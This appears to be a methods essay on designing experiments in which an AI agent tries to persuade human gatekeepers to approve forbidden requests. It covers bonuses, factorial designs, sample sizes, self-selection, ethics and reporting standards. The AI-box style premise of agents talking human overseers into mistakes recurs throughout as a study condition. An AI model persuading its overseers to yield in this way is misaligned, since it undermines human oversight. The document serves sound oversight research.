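No group came for the $1,000 and received only $60, because those participants would have reason to feel cheated. Without that group, the study can't test whether the bonus has more effect on people who came for it. Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) tested all four combinations of advertised and actual pay in a study of Rwandan primary schools, *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*. They advertised teaching jobs with either a fixed bonus of 20,000 francs or a bonus of 100,000 francs ($136) for the best fifth of teachers. After the teachers had started work, the researchers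 randomly reassigned the two contracts by school. They also gave every new recruit 80,000 francs for staying the year, so a teacher who had hoped for 100,000 could still get it under the fixed contract. Nobody turned down the new contract. Copying this in the gatekeeping study would mean paying $1,000 to everyone in the missing group, whatever they decided.

By the second year in Rwanda, working under performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.16 standard deviations, and the total effect, including recruitment, was 0.20. The teachers who answered the performance-pay advertisements gave less to pupils in a dictator game, but they taught at least as well as the others. A large advertised bonus might likewise attract gatekeepers who are more selfish but no worse at guarding.

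Leaving payment out of the invitation would not make recruitment neutral. Abeler and Nosenzo, in *Self-selection into laboratory experiments*, found that two-thirds fewer students signed up when the invitation email did not mention payment.

### Why the effects need testing together

An experiment that assigns stakes and contact at the same time, so that every combination occurs, has a factorial design. Walwyn, Kingkaew and colleagues (2026), in *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions*, describe two traditions in its use. In medicine, researchers often use it to answer two questions with the number of participants needed for one. For example, a trial of 17,187 people with suspected heart attacks tested both aspirin and the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase. The researchers assumed that neither drug changed the effect of the other, so they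 could use all the patients to estimate each effect.

The other tradition began in farming research with the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wanted to find out whether treatments interact, meaning that one changes the effect of another. Under the model of yielding, it takes a larger stake to resist a friend than a stranger, so there is reason to expect an interaction here.

Let y be the yielding rate in each of four groups:

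| | No bonus | $1,000 bonus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar agent | 20% | 10% |
| Familiar agent | 30% | 30% |

The main effect of the bonus is its average effect over both kinds of agent:

½ × [(10 − 20) + (30 − 30)] = −5 points

The interaction is the difference between the two effects:

(30 − 30) − (10 − 20) = 10 points

A large bonus halves yielding to an unfamiliar agent but has no effect on yielding to a familiar one. Someone who read only the main effect would miss this difference and conclude that the bonus helps a little.

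With a yes-or-no outcome, the choice of scale can reverse an interaction. Suppose the bonus cuts yielding from 50% to 35% with a familiar agent and from 10% to 2% with an unfamiliar one. Measured in percentage points, the bonus works better against the familiar agent (15 points compared with 8). Measured in odds, it works better against the unfamiliar agent, because it cuts the odds of yielding by 82%, compared with 46% for the familiar one. Simonsohn (2017), on the blog Data Colada, warns about this problem in logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no outcomes that works with odds. An employer who wants to know how many more guards would hold out needs percentage points. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the data.

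### How many people the study needs

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that really exists. A frequent benchmark is 80%, according to Wharton's *Guidelines for Stat Power Sample Size* (2021). To compare yielding rates p₁ and p₂ with that power, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

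people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For rates of 20% and 10%,

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.09) / 0.01 = 196

so the study needs 392 people in total.

An interaction involves four rates instead of two, and the uncertainty in all four adds up. If outcomes within each group vary about as much as in this example, the sum in the brackets doubles to 0.5. Detecting a 10-point difference between two effects then takes 392 people in each of four cells, or 1,568 in total. Outcomes vary more when rates are closer to 50%, so the four rates in the table above would require about 525 people per cell.

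| What the study has to detect | People per cell | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A 10-point effect | 196 | 392 |
| A 10-point difference between two effects | 392 | 1,568 |
| A 7-point difference between two effects | 800 | 3,200 |
| A 5-point difference between two effects | 1,568 | 6,272 |

The last row needs 16 times as many people as the first. Gelman (2023) uses the same ratio as a default in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, because he thinks it reasonable to expect an interaction about half as large as the main effect. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for an interaction of that size. If the estimated interaction is statistically significant, it will on average be more than three times too large. One of Gelman's readers objected that interactions aren't always smaller than main effects. Gatekeeping may be such a case, but a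 researcher who plans for a large interaction should have evidence for it from a pilot study.

Effects of recruitment may be hardest to detect. Finding the 3-point difference between groups B and C would take about 1,600 people in each. Randomising the invitation by person helps, although colleagues may compare their emails. Leaver and colleagues could randomise their advertisements only across 18 local job markets. Because they had so few markets, they tested several statistical methods on test scores without knowing which teachers had which contract, then committed to the most precise. This made the confidence interval for the advertisement's effect a third narrower than a standard regression would have, equivalent to more than doubling the sample.

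These figures assume that every conversation is independent. If 20 human persuaders each play 20 games, a few unusually good persuaders can affect many of the results. With m games per persuader and a correlation of ρ between the results of one persuader's games, N games are worth only about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. A correlation of 0.05 reduces the 400 games to about 205. Adding persuaders would therefore help more than giving the same 20 more games. An AI persuader has a similar limitation, because thousands of conversations with one model provide little information about the next.

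Testing all three stakes with both kinds of agent takes six cells. At 392 people each, that is 2,352 participants and about $141,000 in flat fees. A researcher who can't afford this could drop the $20 bonus, or test only main effects and say so in advance.

### Paying for large stakes

If 90% of the 784 people with a $1,000 stake earned it, the bonuses would cost about $706,000. Paying only a randomly chosen tenth of them would reduce that to about $71,000. *Shall we pay all?* describes this kind of scheme, in which everyone plays but only some are paid, as a way to run large experiments at lower cost. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* (2024) reports that one in ten is the most common chance of payment.

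A one-in-ten chance of $1,000 probably doesn't have the same effect as a certain $1,000. In tests of risk-taking, Freeborn, McAlvanah and Anderson found that people who had only a chance of being paid were less cautious than people who were certain to be paid, but more cautious than people who were certain to be paid smaller amounts with the same expected value. If gatekeepers respond in the same way, the lottery's effect would fall between those of a certain $100 and a certain $1,000. *Paying 1 or nothing in dictator games* cites a study of how much people would pay for goods, which found no difference between paying everyone, one person in ten and one in a hundred. How much a lottery weakens the incentive may therefore depend on the task, and a small group with guaranteed payment would help to measure this.

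Some studies choose one decision to pay for, instead of one person to pay. Charness, Gneezy and Halladay (2016) explain that this stops participants from hedging, or from changing their behaviour because they have already earned a lot. This method suits a study in which a reviewer handles 50 similar requests, but not this one, because the forbidden request would have only a one-in-50 chance of determining the payment.

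Another option is to run the study where wages are lower. The $136 bonus in Rwanda was about 15% of a teacher's annual salary, and the same share of a $60,000 salary would be $9,000. But reviewers in another country may have different experience with AI, or have to argue with it in a second language. To separate the effect of the stake from the effect of the country, the researcher should run at least the no-bonus groups in both places.

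Neither method gets close to the loss of a career, so the effect of a stake that large would still be a guess.

### Finding out who stayed away

The most direct check on self-selection is to compare participants with people who declined. A company could compare the past approval rates of reviewers who joined the study and reviewers who didn't, if privacy rules allow it. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) made this kind of comparison in *Selection in Surveys*, using a Norwegian survey about work during the pandemic. Statistics Norway invited a random sample of adults and knew the earnings and employment of everyone it invited. Those who took part differed substantially from those who didn't.

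Researchers often try to correct such differences by reweighting, or counting some participants more than others so that the sample matches the population in traits such as age and education. In Norway this did little to reduce the differences, and some common methods made the bias worse. Reweighting works only if participants and non-participants of the same age and education would give the same answers on average. A sample of gatekeepers with the right mix of ages would still be biased if the most easily persuaded people of every age had not taken part.

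Dutz and colleagues recommend randomising the reward for taking part. If self-selection doesn't matter, people who came for a small reward and people who came for a large one should give similar answers. In a gatekeeping study, let p be the share of invited people who take part and y their yielding rate, with L for a low fee and H for a high one. The yielding rate of the extra people whom the high fee attracts is

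(p_H × y_H − p_L × y_L) / (p_H − p_L)

Suppose that 10% join for $60 and 20% of them yield, while 15% join for $120 and 24% of them yield. The extra people yield at a rate of

(0.15 × 0.24 − 0.10 × 0.20) / 0.05 = 32%

which is a warning that those who still declined may be easier to persuade too. The calculation assumes that everyone who would join for $60 would also join for $120, and that the fee itself doesn't affect yielding. To make the assumption about the fee safer, the researcher can raise everyone's fee to $120 before the task starts.

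Paying more is a good way to detect bias, but it doesn't reliably remove it. In Norway, participation rose from 46% with no reward to 52% with a 7% or 10% chance of a $110 card, but the extra participants were even less like the non-participants. Dutz and colleagues think this happened because some people stayed away after seeing the invitation and finding the reward too small, while others never noticed the invitation. Reminder emails and larger rewards changed the mix of participants in opposite directions, so researchers should record who joined only after a reminder.

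A captive group, such as a class or the staff at a training day, avoids much of this problem, but not all. In Thiemann and colleagues' classroom experiment, 90% of the students present took part, but they were only 75% of all first-year students in the two years. Students whose first language wasn't German were less likely to take part, even with an English translation available. At a company, the people missing from a training day might be the busiest reviewers, who may also check requests least carefully.

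### Limits on losses, deception and friendship

Participants in this design can miss out on a bonus but never lose money, unlike the AI-box gatekeepers who would have owed $750. The flat fee also has to be fair pay for their time, so that nobody depends on the bonus. Kaur and colleagues discourage very high bonuses and harsh penalties because these can pressure participants. That advice conflicts with the need to test large stakes, particularly in a poor country, where $1,000 might be hard to turn down. A reasonable compromise is to make the task harmless, explain the odds of payment clearly and let people leave with their full fee at any time.

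Researchers can give group B a surprise bonus without lying if the invitation says that pay may be higher than the stated amount but never lower. Karlan and Zinman's surprises also only benefited borrowers. Researchers should tell participants that the agent may say false things, because participants can't give informed consent to the conversation otherwise. This warning may make them more suspicious than real reviewers, so every group should get the same one.

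Captive groups, such as employees, need special care because their members may not feel free to refuse. The employer shouldn't learn who declined or how any individual performed.

Recruiting friends as participants can damage their friendship, which money can't repair. Both friends should agree beforehand that one may try to talk the other into a mistake, and either should be able to withdraw without the other finding out why. The researcher should decide in advance whether the persuader will learn the gatekeeper's decision. Keeping it secret protects the friendship, but it also removes the fear of disappointing a friend, which may be part of what the researcher wants to measure.

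### How human-AI studies choose and document pay

Few studies give readers enough information to judge these matters. Kaur and colleagues reviewed 97 papers and found that researchers usually did not explain how they had chosen the amount of pay. Some referred to the minimum wage or the recruitment platform's advice. Only five papers discussed how the researchers had explained the payment scheme to participants. In one study, researchers told participants that at least the top half would get a $2 bonus, but paid it to everyone.

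Researchers gave a purpose for using incentives in 36 of the papers, mostly to make the study more realistic. It is doubtful that a bonus of a dollar or two achieves that, and the few papers that varied pay had mixed results. The review reports 41 papers with base pay and no bonus, but its other totals imply 36.

Kaur and colleagues propose a five-step process called the Incentive-Tuning Framework:

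1. Decide what the payment is for, such as fairness, effort or realistic stakes.
2. Set the base pay, using the difficulty of the task, wage standards and a pilot study.
3. Design any bonus, including its size, what it rewards and how performance translates into money.
4. Ask participants whether the pay seemed fair and whether it motivated them.
5. Consider how the payment may have affected the results.

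Kaur and colleagues apply it to a published study in which people planned trips with an AI's help and earned £0.20 for each correct answer. One option was to pay extra for being right when the AI was wrong, which would discourage people from copying the AI. They decided against this because the study was meant to measure how much people rely on AI when nobody pays them to do otherwise. Similarly, a bonus for refusing forbidden requests suits a gatekeeping experiment that tests what a motivated guard would do, but it would distort a study of how carefully people check by default.

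The framework would make studies easier to compare, and its template takes only a few sentences to fill in. Kaur and colleagues have not yet tested whether using the framework improves results. It covers only money, so it has no step for relationships between participants and treats recruitment mainly as a question of fair and sufficient pay.

### What to report

A reader should be able to find the following in any human oversight experiment:

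- **Stakes:** the flat fee, the bonus or penalty, what triggers it, the chance of actual payment and the amounts people received, compared with local wages.
- **Belief:** whether participants understood the payment rule, expected to be paid and cared about the money.
- **Relationships:** who knew whom, including ties to the researchers and the AI's developer, and how much experience participants had with the AI.
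- **Recruitment:** the exact invitation, how many people saw it, how many joined or dropped out, and what is known about the rest.
- **Task:** the prevalence of faulty or dangerous items, and what participants knew about it.
- **Analysis:** which effects and interactions the researchers planned to test, the smallest ones they could reliably detect, and every game or attempt, including failures.

The table gives the likely direction of each bias compared with real use. Where the direction depends on the setting, it gives the condition.

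| Feature of the study | Gatekeeping | Persuasion | Red-teaming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small personal stakes | AI looks more dangerous if real guards would lose a lot by yielding, but safer if their employer mainly punishes delays | AI looks more persuasive if real persuadees would have more to lose, and its lead over humans looks larger if the human persuaders have little to win | AI looks safer, because testers give up sooner |
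| Relationships that differ from real use | AI looks safer if participants face strangers but real requests would come from a colleague or a trusted assistant | AI looks less persuasive if people would trust a familiar assistant more, but more persuasive if they would learn to discount its advice | AI looks safer if testers depend on the developer for work or access |
| Self-selection | AI looks safer if people who find it hard to refuse stay away, but more dangerous if the firmest people do | AI looks more persuasive if open-minded people volunteer, but less persuasive if sceptics do | AI looks safer if the best attackers stay away, but more dangerous than in ordinary use if most testers are keen hackers |
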